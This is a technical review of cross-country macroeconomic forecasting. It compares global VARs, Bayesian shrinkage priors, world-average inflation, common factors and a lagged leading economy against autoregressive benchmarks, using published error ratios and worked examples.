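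Latin America explains the odd pair of inflation ratios, 0.73 and 1.23. The averages with and without the region imply that the one-quarter-ahead inflation forecast error in its five economies averaged about 3.0 percentage points for the AR(1), 1.7 for the GVAR and 0.8 for the random walk. Several of these countries had hyperinflation in the 1980s, so models fitted to data from 1979 forecast that inflation would drift back up towards an average that no longer applied. The random walk avoided this error because it started from the latest figure. The GVAR's large gain over the AR(1) in the full panel therefore comes mostly from countries where both models forecast poorly.

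### Averaging over windows

Pesaran and colleagues averaged forecasts because they did not know when the relationships between variables had changed or which version of the model was right. Suppose a country's average growth fell from 3% to 2% forty quarters before the forecast date, and growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The forecaster uses the average of past growth as an estimate of the current average. The table shows how far that estimate is likely to be from the true 2%.

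| Estimation window | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 quarters | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 80 quarters | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 60 quarters | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 40 quarters | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 20 quarters | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average of the five forecasts | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Only the 40-quarter window beats the average, and a forecaster would have to know the date of the break to choose it. Without a break, averaging would have raised the error from 0.20 to 0.25, a modest increase given the protection it offers against breaks.

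The ten windows in the actual test gave much less protection than this. They start between 1979Q1 and 1981Q2, so their lengths differ by at most nine quarters. With the break in the example, the bias would range from 0.60 to 0.56, and averaging would hardly change it. Pesaran and colleagues got similar results with start dates two quarters apart, but those windows also all begin by 1983.

There may also have been fewer damaging breaks than feared. Earlier tests on the same GVAR had found instability mainly in the size of the errors, which changed in 47% of the equations, with the changes clustered between 1985 and 1992. Such changes make a forecast more or less certain without biasing it. However, forecasts can fail even when the country equations are stable. If foreign output starts to behave differently, the forecast for Korean output goes wrong even if Korean output responds to foreign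 output as it did before.

### Averaging over models

The choice among models is enormous. A country with six domestic variables can have six different numbers of long-run relations, counting zero and excluding the maximum. Over 26 economies this gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible GVARs. (Pesaran and colleagues print 2.1 × 10¹⁵, but their own product is a thousand times larger.) They used 19:

- two GVARs from earlier research, one of which imposes long-run relations from economic theory, such as purchasing power parity
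- nine that drop all long-run relations and model only growth rates
- eight that keep long-run relations for the ten industrialised economies and China and drop them for the other 15

Most of the gain in accuracy came from averaging over these models. The GVAR of Dees and colleagues, averaged over the ten windows but not over models, was less accurate than the AR(1) for all six variables across all economies. The ratios of its error to that of the AR(1) were 1.01 for inflation, 1.03 for output, 1.08 for exchange rates, 1.14 for equity prices, 1.24 for short-term rates and 1.29 for long-term rates. Averaging over the 19 models as well cut its output error by 10% and its inflation error by 28%.

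The gain probably comes from averaging, which cancels some of each model's estimation noise and pulls the forecast towards simpler models. Many of the models in the average have few coefficients and no long-run relations. Pesaran and colleagues gave every model equal weight, and they cite a survey of forecast combinations in which equal weights proved hard to beat.

Forecasters can also average over different choices of country weights. *Weighting schemes in global VAR modelling* sets out to do this by combining GVARs with different weights according to their predictive likelihood, a measure of how well each one has forecast.

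After removing the five Latin American economies, Pesaran and colleagues also dropped equity prices and long-term interest rates from the model. The average output error in the ten industrialised economies and China stayed at 0.522. For all 21 remaining economies, the published average rises from 0.622 to 0.771, yet the difference is not statistically significant. The rise is almost certainly due to an arithmetic error. The 0.622 figure fits a sum over 21 economies divided by 26, the number before the removal, and dividing by 21 gives 0.770. The inflation figures show the same pattern.

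Financial variables made no difference on average, though they improved forecasts for some countries. Dropping them raised the forecast error from 0.182 to 0.201 for the United States and from 0.226 to 0.264 for Canada, but lowered it from 0.250 to 0.207 for the euro area. Financial markets were quiet in 2004 and 2005, so this test could easily miss information that matters in a crisis.

### Shrinkage instead of averaging

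A Bayesian forecaster restrains a large model directly. A prior states how big each coefficient is likely to be before the data come in, and the final estimate is a compromise between the prior and the data. Suppose least squares puts the effect of foreign output at 0.30, with a standard error of 0.20, and the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. The data then get a weight of

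0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.2

and the estimate shrinks to 0.06. A stronger estimate of 0.60 would shrink to 0.12.

The Minnesota prior assumes that each series follows a random walk and that every other coefficient, including those on foreign variables, is near zero, with tighter limits on longer lags. In a GVAR, the forecaster therefore starts from a random walk for every country's variables and departs from it only where the data strongly support doing so.

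A selection prior shrinks weak estimates more than strong ones. It assumes that each coefficient comes from one of two distributions centred on zero, one very narrow and one very wide. Crespo Cuaresma, Feldkircher and Huber (2016), in *Forecasting with Global Vector Autoregressive Models*, set the two standard deviations at 0.1 and 10 times the estimate's standard error and treated the two distributions as equally likely in advance. In the example, the weak estimate of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.07, but the strong one of 0.60 shrinks only to 0.53.

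The study compared these priors on quarterly data for 36 countries. The models have seven domestic variables, including total credit. The first estimation sample ended in 2003, and the test covered the 40 quarters from 2004 to 2013. The main benchmark was an autoregression with five lags, also estimated with shrinkage, which made it better built than the AR(1) in the 2008 study.

One quarter ahead, GVARs with any of the shrinkage priors beat the autoregression on average, except for total credit, where two of the priors only matched it. Four quarters ahead, the autoregression was hard to beat. A GVAR without shrinkage forecast poorly, and those with shrinkage gained less over the autoregression than they had at one quarter.

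In the same study, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues also forecast each country with a Bayesian VAR that used the selection prior and only that country's variables. The GVAR with the selection prior differs from these country models only in its foreign variables, which makes this comparison more informative. One quarter ahead, that GVAR did not have a lower average RMSE than the country models; only a GVAR with a version of the Minnesota prior did. The foreign variables helped more when the researchers scored the whole forecast distribution, and the GVAR with the selection prior then came first at both horizons.

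Two details limit the result. The researchers smoothed the 2% of observations they classed as outliers, mostly inflation rates early in the sample, which favoured models that adapt slowly. Even so, Latin America remained the hardest region to forecast. For inflation, credit and short-term rates, relative errors varied across its countries about three to four times as widely as elsewhere. An earlier version of the study, the working paper *Forecasting with Bayesian global vector autoregressive models*, reports gains on inflation, output and exchange rates but finds univariate models hard to beat on interest rates. That matches the pattern of 2004 and 2005, except for exchange rates.

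A forecaster can also shrink each country's coefficients towards those of other countries instead of towards zero. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak (2026) provide software for this in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars*. Each country has its own VAR, and the prior centres its coefficients on global values, so the estimates for a country with a short data history draw on data from the others. The package also runs recursive out-of-sample tests, so a forecaster can check whether this shrinkage improves the forecasts.

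### What a joint forecast adds

Dovern and colleagues found a large advantage for a GVAR in forecasting countries jointly. They also used 36 countries and the years 2004 to 2013, and their benchmark was again a set of single-country Bayesian VARs with the same prior. They graded forecasts with the log predictive score, the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigned to the actual outcome, with higher scores being better. They split the score into one part for how well the model forecast each series alone and another for how well it forecast the co-movement among them.

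| | GVAR, 1 quarter | Country models, 1 quarter | GVAR, 4 quarters | Country models, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score | 314.6 | 271.6 | 169.6 | 123.8 |
| Each series alone | 270.8 | 270.3 | 149.6 | 173.4 |
| Co-movement | 43.8 | 1.3 | 20.0 | −49.6 |

The GVAR's advantage comes entirely from co-movement among the series. For single series, it tied with the country models one quarter ahead and did worse four quarters ahead. Its four-quarter deficit of 23.8 points is spread over about 200 series, so for a typical series it assigned the actual outcome a density about 11% lower than the country models did.

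The correlation between countries' growth matters for some forecasting questions. Suppose a model forecasts growth of 1% in each of two countries, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each country then has a 16% chance of a contraction. The chance of a contraction in both is 2.5% if their growth is independent, but nearly 10% if the correlation is 0.8. A bank that lends in both countries needs to know the chance that both contract, while a forecaster who reports one growth figure per country does not.

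The benchmark also makes the GVAR's advantage look larger than it is. Dovern and colleagues' country models assume that shocks in different countries are uncorrelated, so they were bound to forecast co-movement badly. A forecaster could link the single-country forecasts afterwards, using the correlations among past forecast errors. The test does not measure how much of the 43 points this would recover.

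Smaller tests in their review also gave mixed results. Assenmacher found that a small GVAR for Switzerland was about as accurate as widely used benchmarks. For South Africa, de Waal, van Eyden and Gupta found that a GVAR with many countries beat one limited to the three main trading partners, but a single-country Bayesian VAR and a plain autoregression tended to beat both.

### Larger models and longer tests

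Later studies used more data and found little to support the trade-weighted GVAR. Feldkircher, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian inference and forecasting in huge-dimensional multi-country VARs*, used 487 monthly series for 38 countries and tested forecasts from 2007 to 2019. Their model lets every series depend on every other. With two lags, each equation has 974 lag coefficients, but the first estimation sample has only 71 months. A horseshoe prior makes estimation possible by pulling most coefficients almost to zero while leaving the few large ones nearly unchanged.

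The three competing models were a Bayesian GVAR, single-country Bayesian VARs, and single-country VARs with ten common factors from foreign data. The table restates the published errors as ratios to those of the plain single-country VARs. The averages weight countries by GDP, so the United States counts heavily.

| Variable | GVAR, 1 month | Foreign factors, 1 month | Largest model, 1 month | GVAR, 12 months | Foreign factors, 12 months | Largest model, 12 months |
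|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity prices | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Industrial production | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Long-term interest rate | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Inflation | 1.20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The GVAR forecast less accurately than the single-country models in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 20%. Foreign factors made almost no difference. The largest model improved forecasts of industrial production by 7% and of inflation by 2% a year ahead, so foreign data did help there, though not as a single trade-weighted average. The published table labels its errors as mean absolute errors in one place and RMSEs in another, so the exact measure is uncertain, but this does not affect the models' ranking.

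The largest model produced better density forecasts of US inflation than a model of the United States alone. Other countries' data therefore seem to help predict inflation in the economy that most GVARs treat as the source of shocks.

Of these later tests, only the 2025 study of a sparse matrix model reports results for a separate autoregression for each series as well as for single-country VARs and a GVAR. It covers ten advanced economies and five variables, with a rolling window of 120 quarters and a test period from 2009 to 2019. The table converts the published mean squared errors to RMSE ratios against the autoregression.

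| Variable | Single-country VAR | GVAR | One VAR of all 50 series | Sparse matrix model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| Inflation | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.77 | 1.07 |
| Equity prices | 1.03 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.13 |
| Short-term interest rate | 1.29 | 1.66 | 2.57 | 1.19 |
| Long-term interest rate | 1.04 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.02 |

The autoregression had the lowest error for four of the five variables. The exception was output growth, where its mean squared error was 0.836, against 0.800 for the sparse matrix model, a gap of about 2% in RMSE. The single-country VAR, which uses no foreign data, had an error of 0.803, so almost all of that small improvement comes from other domestic variables.

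Adding foreign averages to the single-country VARs made the forecasts worse for all five variables, by 2% for output and 56% for equity prices. A likely cause is the step in which the forecaster solves all the countries together. Suppose each country's equity price growth equals 0.05 times its own last value plus c times the foreign average in the same quarter. Averaging over countries gives

average growth = 0.05 / (1 − c) × last quarter's average growth

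If c is 0.85, last quarter's average has a coefficient of 0.33. If c is instead estimated at 0.95, the coefficient rises to 1, and the model forecasts that every boom or slump in world equity prices will continue undiminished. Equity prices move together closely, so c is high, and a small error in it makes the forecasts much worse. Output is less synchronised, which may be why the GVAR's output forecasts fell least short of the benchmarks.

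### Whether anyone switched off the dominant economy

To attribute a forecasting gain to the dominant economy, one has to compare the same model with and without it. The table shows what was removed in each comparison.

| Test | Test years | What the comparison removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pesaran and colleagues | 2004–2005 | Everything except the series' own past |
| Dovern and colleagues | 2004–2013 | All foreign variables; separately, links between advanced and emerging economies |
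| Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues | 2004–2013 | Everything except the series' own past; all foreign variables; shrinkage |
| Feldkircher and colleagues | 2007–2019 | All foreign variables |
| Sparse matrix model | 2009–2019 | Everything except the series' own past; all foreign variables |

None of the five tests removed only the United States, so their gains are not evidence for a dominant economy. The first three follow Dees and colleagues and give the United States a special role only through the oil price. Pesaran and colleagues listed the question of which economies matter most for forecasting small ones as future work.

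Dovern and colleagues tested how much the links between 20 advanced and 16 emerging economies help forecasts by setting the trade weights between the two groups to zero, rescaling the remaining weights and forecasting again. One quarter ahead, the average joint score fell by 67.0 for the emerging economies and by 16.8 for the advanced ones. Four quarters ahead, it fell by 18.9 for the emerging economies but rose by 26.7 for the advanced ones, whose forecasts were better without the links.

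A dominant economy among the advanced countries would produce this asymmetry. But the group also contains Japan, the United Kingdom and most of the euro area, and the scores reflect both co-movement and the accuracy of single forecasts. The averages may also depend on a few quarters of the financial crisis, since the chart of quarterly differences has a scale that extends to −750.

The sparse matrix model's estimates provide weak evidence that the United States dominates other advanced economies. American variables do not systematically predict Japanese variables and only weakly predict those of the euro area, but American output growth and short-term interest rates help predict Canadian variables. These estimates measure lagged effects, so the United States could still have a strong influence within the same quarter, though that would be of little use in forecasting.

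All five test periods end by 2019, so they miss the pandemic and the inflation of 2021 to 2023, when American inflation rose some months before European inflation and a model with a separate American variable had its best chance to improve forecasts. A forecaster could estimate two otherwise identical GVARs on data to 2019, one with American variables in the other countries' equations and one without, and compare their inflation forecasts up to 2023Q3, when the GVAR database ends.

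## Choosing between a leading economy, a world average and a common factor

A forecaster who doesn't need a full world model can add one foreign series to each country's autoregression. The usual candidates are the leading economy's latest figure, an average across many countries, and a common factor estimated from those countries' data.

Leader: yᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ = aᵢ + ρᵢyᵢₜ + βᵢx₀ₜ + uᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ

Average: yᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ = aᵢ + ρᵢyᵢₜ + δᵢx*ᵢₜ + uᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ

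Factor: yᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ = aᵢ + ρᵢyᵢₜ + ψᵢfₜ + uᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ

Here x₀ₜ is the US figure, x*ᵢₜ is the average and fₜ is the factor. All three are weighted sums of the same national figures. The leader equation puts all the weight on the United States, while the average uses trade weights or equal weights. The factor's weights come from the estimation procedure. Principal components sets them without regard to the series being forecast, while partial least squares gives more weight to countries whose figures move with that series.

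### When the three agree

Suppose a forecaster has data for 25 countries, ten of them European, and wants to forecast a 26th. Shared shocks have a variance of 1, and the country-specific shocks in each of the 25 countries have a variance of 0.5. The 26th country reacts to the shared shock a quarter later, with a coefficient of 0.7, and its own shocks have a variance of 1. It does 80% of its trade with the ten European countries. No shock is predictable, so the 26th country's past data don't improve the forecast. The table gives RMSE ratios relative to a forecast without foreign data, assuming the coefficients are known.

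| Source of the shared shock | American figure | Equal-weighted average | Trade-weighted average | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, hits all 25 at once | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| United States, the other 24 react in the same quarter | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| United States, the other 24 react a quarter later | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Europe, with a separate shock shared by the other 15 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

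In the first row, the American figure does worse because it mixes the worldwide shock with America's own. In the second, the choice makes little difference, since a dominant economy acts as a common factor for its followers. The forecaster needs the leader's own figure only in the third row, because the shock has already reached the 26th country by the time the other countries' figures reflect it.

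The last row shows a weakness of estimated factors. The first principal component follows the larger bloc, which here is the wrong one. Adding a second component would lower the ratio to 0.83 but require estimating another coefficient.

### World average inflation

*Global Inflation* (Ciccarelli and Mojon, 2010) makes the best-known case for a world average. It finds that one common factor accounts for nearly 70% of the variance of inflation in 22 OECD countries, and that national rates tend to return to the global rate. Its forecasting equation adds a simple average of the 22 inflation rates to lags of a country's own inflation. The table shows the model's mean RMSE ratio across the 22 countries for 1995–2006, as reported in a 2008 draft.

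| Benchmark | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Random walk | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Phillips curve with industrial production, oil and money | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Much of the gain over the autoregression probably arises because, as with Latin America in 2004 and 2005, the autoregression forecasts that inflation will return to an old, higher average. Portugal's four-quarter ratio is 0.39 against the autoregression but 0.98 against the random walk. For the United States, the ratio against the autoregression is 0.97.

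The random walk in that table is also a weak benchmark because it uses only the latest quarter's inflation rate, which is noisy. Atkeson and Ohanian's version of "no change" uses average inflation over the past four quarters. If quarterly inflation is a slow trend plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the latest quarter measures the trend with a root-mean-square error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.75 for the four-quarter average. Gillitzer and McCarthy (2019), in *Does global inflation help forecast inflation in industrialized countries?*, found that the global inflation model does not improve on this smoother benchmark, but that adding the global factor to the benchmark made its forecasts more accurate at longer horizons. *The Elusive Predictive Ability of Global Inflation* (2016), a study of monthly data for 31 OECD countries, reduces the risk of a weak comparison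 by using a family of benchmark models.

Mikolajun and Lodge (2016), in *Advanced economy inflation*, offer an explanation for the unstable gains. They estimated Phillips curves, which relate inflation to expected inflation and spare capacity, for 19 advanced economies. Global inflation improved forecasts from models estimated on data since 1970 but was much less useful in those estimated on data since the 1990s. It was usually insignificant once the equations included survey forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead, and models with those expectations forecast better than models with global inflation. They conclude that global inflation improves forecasts by tracking slow trends in inflation. When most central banks hold inflation near 2%, the global average barely moves, so it adds little beyond the constant in the equation. Global spare capacity did no better, and commodity prices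 were the only global variable they would keep.

Medeiros, Schütte and Soussi (2023), in *Global Inflation*, reached a more favourable result with a wider panel. They forecast monthly inflation in 91 countries from 2000 to 2019, re-estimating each model on a rolling window of about 20 years. An autoregression with a global average and a regional average clearly beat the plain autoregression and was competitive with a penalised regression that could also draw on every other country's inflation rate. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did best overall, with their largest relative gains in the recession of 2008–09. Inflation was still far from stable in many of the countries, so there was more trend for the average to capture than in the advanced economies. Because the two averages were added to the model together, the test cannot separate the world's contribution from the region's.

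Kearns, in *Global inflation forecasts*, averages survey forecasts of national inflation instead of past inflation rates. This average predicts global inflation a year ahead but not further. For some countries, adding it improves regressions that already include the country's own survey forecast.

### Does estimating the factor help?

For inflation in advanced economies, an estimated factor adds little to a simple average. In Ciccarelli and Mojon's data, the average explains 71% of the variance of national inflation and the estimated factor explains 69%. Mikolajun and Lodge dropped their principal component because it was essentially the same as the average. Medeiros and colleagues built their global and regional measures in three ways, including with a neural network, and their forecasts beat the autoregression each time.

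Results may differ when a panel contains distinct groups of countries. Cepni and Clements (2023), in *How local is the local inflation factor?*, forecast monthly inflation in six emerging European countries, using partial least squares to build factors from inflation rates in 98 countries. They first added factors from each country's own economic and price data to an autoregression, then added the foreign factors, so comparing the two steps isolates the foreign contribution. The table shows RMSE ratios relative to the model with only domestic factors, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

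| Country | Global factors, 1 month | Global factors, 6 months | Global factors, 12 months | Developed-country factors, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Czech Republic | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Greece | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Hungary | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Poland | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Romania | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

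The global factors reduced forecast errors in five of the six countries at six months and in four at twelve months. Factors from developed countries alone helped only Romania at twelve months. This weakens the case for using one large, rich economy as the predictor for this region.

Cepni and Clements also report much larger gains over the autoregression. At twelve months, the model with domestic and global factors has an RMSE 27% to 58% lower. Domestic factors alone account for most of that gain in every country but Romania. Inflation fell across the region for much of the test period, which again puts the autoregression at a disadvantage.

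For output, the evidence in favour of a common factor comes largely from the Great Recession. Bjørnland, Ravazzolo and Thorsrud (2017), in *Forecasting GDP with Global Components*, compared a model with a global business-cycle factor to a purely domestic model across a large panel of countries. The global factor improved GDP forecasts, but the advantage emerged with that recession, with no similar shift earlier in the test period. Feldkircher and colleagues also included the recession in their sample, but found that foreign factors made almost no difference to single-country forecasts.

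### Surveys that arrive early

Official GDP figures appear weeks after a quarter ends, and some countries publish much later than others. Purchasing managers' indices (PMIs), which come from monthly company surveys on topics such as orders and output, are available sooner. In *A Multi-Country Approach to Forecasting Output Growth Using PMIs*, Chudik, Grossman and Pesaran (2014) measured how much PMIs add to growth forecasts for 48 countries that produce 92% of world output.

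For the current quarter, PMIs lowered the average mean squared error by 15–20%, or about 8–11% in RMSE. The gain held across forecasting methods and countries. PMIs added little beyond the current quarter because they measure current conditions, and much of that information is no longer useful a quarter later. The test period, 2006Q1 to 2013Q2, includes the financial crisis, when forecasts made without up-to-date data would have had unusually large errors. The averages weight countries by GDP, so they mostly reflect large economies.

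The same study compares ways of handling many predictors, with 87 candidates for each country. Chudik and colleagues tried LASSO, ridge regression (which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero), factor models and partial least squares. They also used a GVAR with the extra equation described earlier, in which cross-country averages stand in for the factors. This GVAR forecast the current quarter as well as the other methods did and tended to do significantly better for later quarters. The forecaster also avoids the difficult choice of exactly how many factors to use, and only has to set an upper limit and include that many averages.

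Chudik and colleagues also show how a GVAR can use the figures that arrive early when countries publish on different dates. In a single equation, the forecaster can do something similar by using, say, the American figure for the current quarter and the Italian figure for the previous one.

### Several sources at once

Pesaran and Smith included all three kinds of foreign information among 52 candidate predictors of British inflation. The candidates were 26 series and their changes, including trade-weighted foreign inflation and output, American inflation, output and interest rates, Chinese output, and commodity prices. Each model forecast annual inflation for the 13 quarters from 2020Q1 to 2023Q1. The first row of the table gives the autoregression's RMSE in percentage points, and the other rows give ratios to it.

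| Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, RMSE in points | 0.91 | 1.60 | 3.25 |
| Autoregression plus foreign inflation | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| LASSO on all 52 candidates | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Autoregression plus OCMT selections | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Foreign inflation plus OCMT selections | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Foreign inflation plus LASSO selections | 0.96 | 1.82 | 1.38 |
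| Bank of England | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.92 |

Adding only the level and change of trade-weighted foreign inflation gave the lowest error at one and two quarters. With those terms included, OCMT selected no other variables one quarter ahead, so the two rows are identical at that horizon. Letting LASSO add more variables made the forecasts worse at every horizon.

The only winner that beats foreign inflation is the OCMT model four quarters ahead. Its 0.76 is due to a very high forecast for 2022Q2, made after the model selected 12 extra variables from the sample ending in 2021Q2. Pesaran and Smith did not test whether any of these differences are significant, because 13 overlapping errors are too few. The errors also come from a period when inflation was surging globally and foreign data should be most useful.

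LASSO's selections are the closest thing here to a direct comparison between a leading economy and an average. Across the 46 samples for the three horizons, LASSO selected trade-weighted foreign inflation every time from among several similar foreign series. It selected American inflation four times and never selected American output or interest rates. The samples overlap heavily, so this is closer to one result than to 46. The consistent selection of the average is what the last row of the earlier example would suggest for a country that trades mostly with Europe.

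Foreign inflation helps forecast British inflation mainly through its most recent change. In a regression for next quarter's British inflation, using data from 1979 to 2022, the coefficient is 0.52 on current foreign inflation and −0.43 on foreign inflation a quarter earlier. A one-point rise in foreign inflation therefore adds about half a point to the next forecast. If foreign inflation then stays at the new level, its direct effect drops to 0.09 points, though part of the initial increase lasts because British inflation is itself persistent.

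The same regressions show that a variable can affect inflation without helping much to forecast it. A change in the oil price clearly affects British inflation in the same quarter, with a t-statistic of 3.9, but the previous quarter's change has a t-statistic of only 1.4.

### The case for a lagged leader

The strongest evidence for a lagged leader concerns stock returns. *International Stock Return Predictability* (Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, 2013) found that past American returns helped predict returns in other industrialised countries, while past returns elsewhere seldom helped predict American ones. This is the pattern in the third row of the example, in which the leader moves first and the rest follow later. But stock prices are public within seconds and are never revised, while GDP figures arrive late and are revised for years, so the result needs a separate test for output and inflation.

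For inflation, the evidence on a leading economy is indirect and mostly unfavourable. Ciccarelli and Mojon's draft reports that almost no country markedly leads or lags global inflation. They also divided the uncertainty about inflation in eight large economies into common shocks, spillovers from other countries, and each country's own shocks. A year or more ahead, spillovers account for 9–15% on average, and common shocks for half or more. The small spillover share does not rule out a leader, because their method assumes that a national shock cannot reach other countries within the quarter, and so would count an American shock that did as a common shock.

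In the sparse matrix model described earlier, American output growth helps predict Canadian variables but not Japanese ones, so a leading economy's lagged growth may mainly help forecast its close neighbours.

A forecaster can run the stock-return test on macroeconomic data by comparing the out-of-sample errors of each country's inflation autoregression with those of the same equation plus lagged American inflation. The forecaster then reverses the roles, adding that country's lagged inflation to the American equation. If lagged American inflation improves forecasts for Belgium about as much as lagged Belgian inflation improves forecasts for the United States, both countries are probably responding to something else.

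### What favours each choice

An average of a few countries can work nearly as well as an average of many. In the first row of the example, averaging five countries gives a ratio of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for all 25, because five are enough to cancel most of the national noise. A forecaster with a small panel therefore has little reason to estimate a factor. Factors become worth estimating in large panels that contain several blocs, where partial least squares or regional averages are safer than a single principal component.

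Data for a leading economy are available sooner than a world average if its statistical office publishes earlier than others. An average of 33 countries is incomplete until the slowest office reports, though a forecaster can fill the gaps with PMIs or average the countries that have already published.

A leading economy is also the easiest choice to explain. For example, a forecaster can say that the forecast rose by 0.3 because American inflation rose by a point. A trade-weighted average takes slightly more explanation. An estimated factor is harder to explain because its weights change whenever the forecaster re-estimates it, and its scale and sign are arbitrary. Pesaran and Smith point out that a hard-to-interpret model is a serious handicap when policymakers have to justify a decision in public.

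A world average is the most robust choice if the leading economy changes. If China replaced the United States as the main source of shocks, the leader equation would keep using American data until the forecaster noticed, which could take a long time because the tests for dominance need decades of observations. A trade-weighted average would shift towards China as its share of trade grew, and an equal-weighted average would need no change.

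A forecaster can also start with the average and then test the leader on top of it:

yᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ = aᵢ + ρᵢyᵢₜ + δᵢx*ᵢₜ + βᵢx₀ₜ + uᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ

If other countries follow the United States within the same quarter, as in the second row of the example, including the American term reduces the forecast error by about as much as estimating the extra coefficient from 100 quarters of data increases it. If they follow a quarter later, the term cuts the error by 18%.
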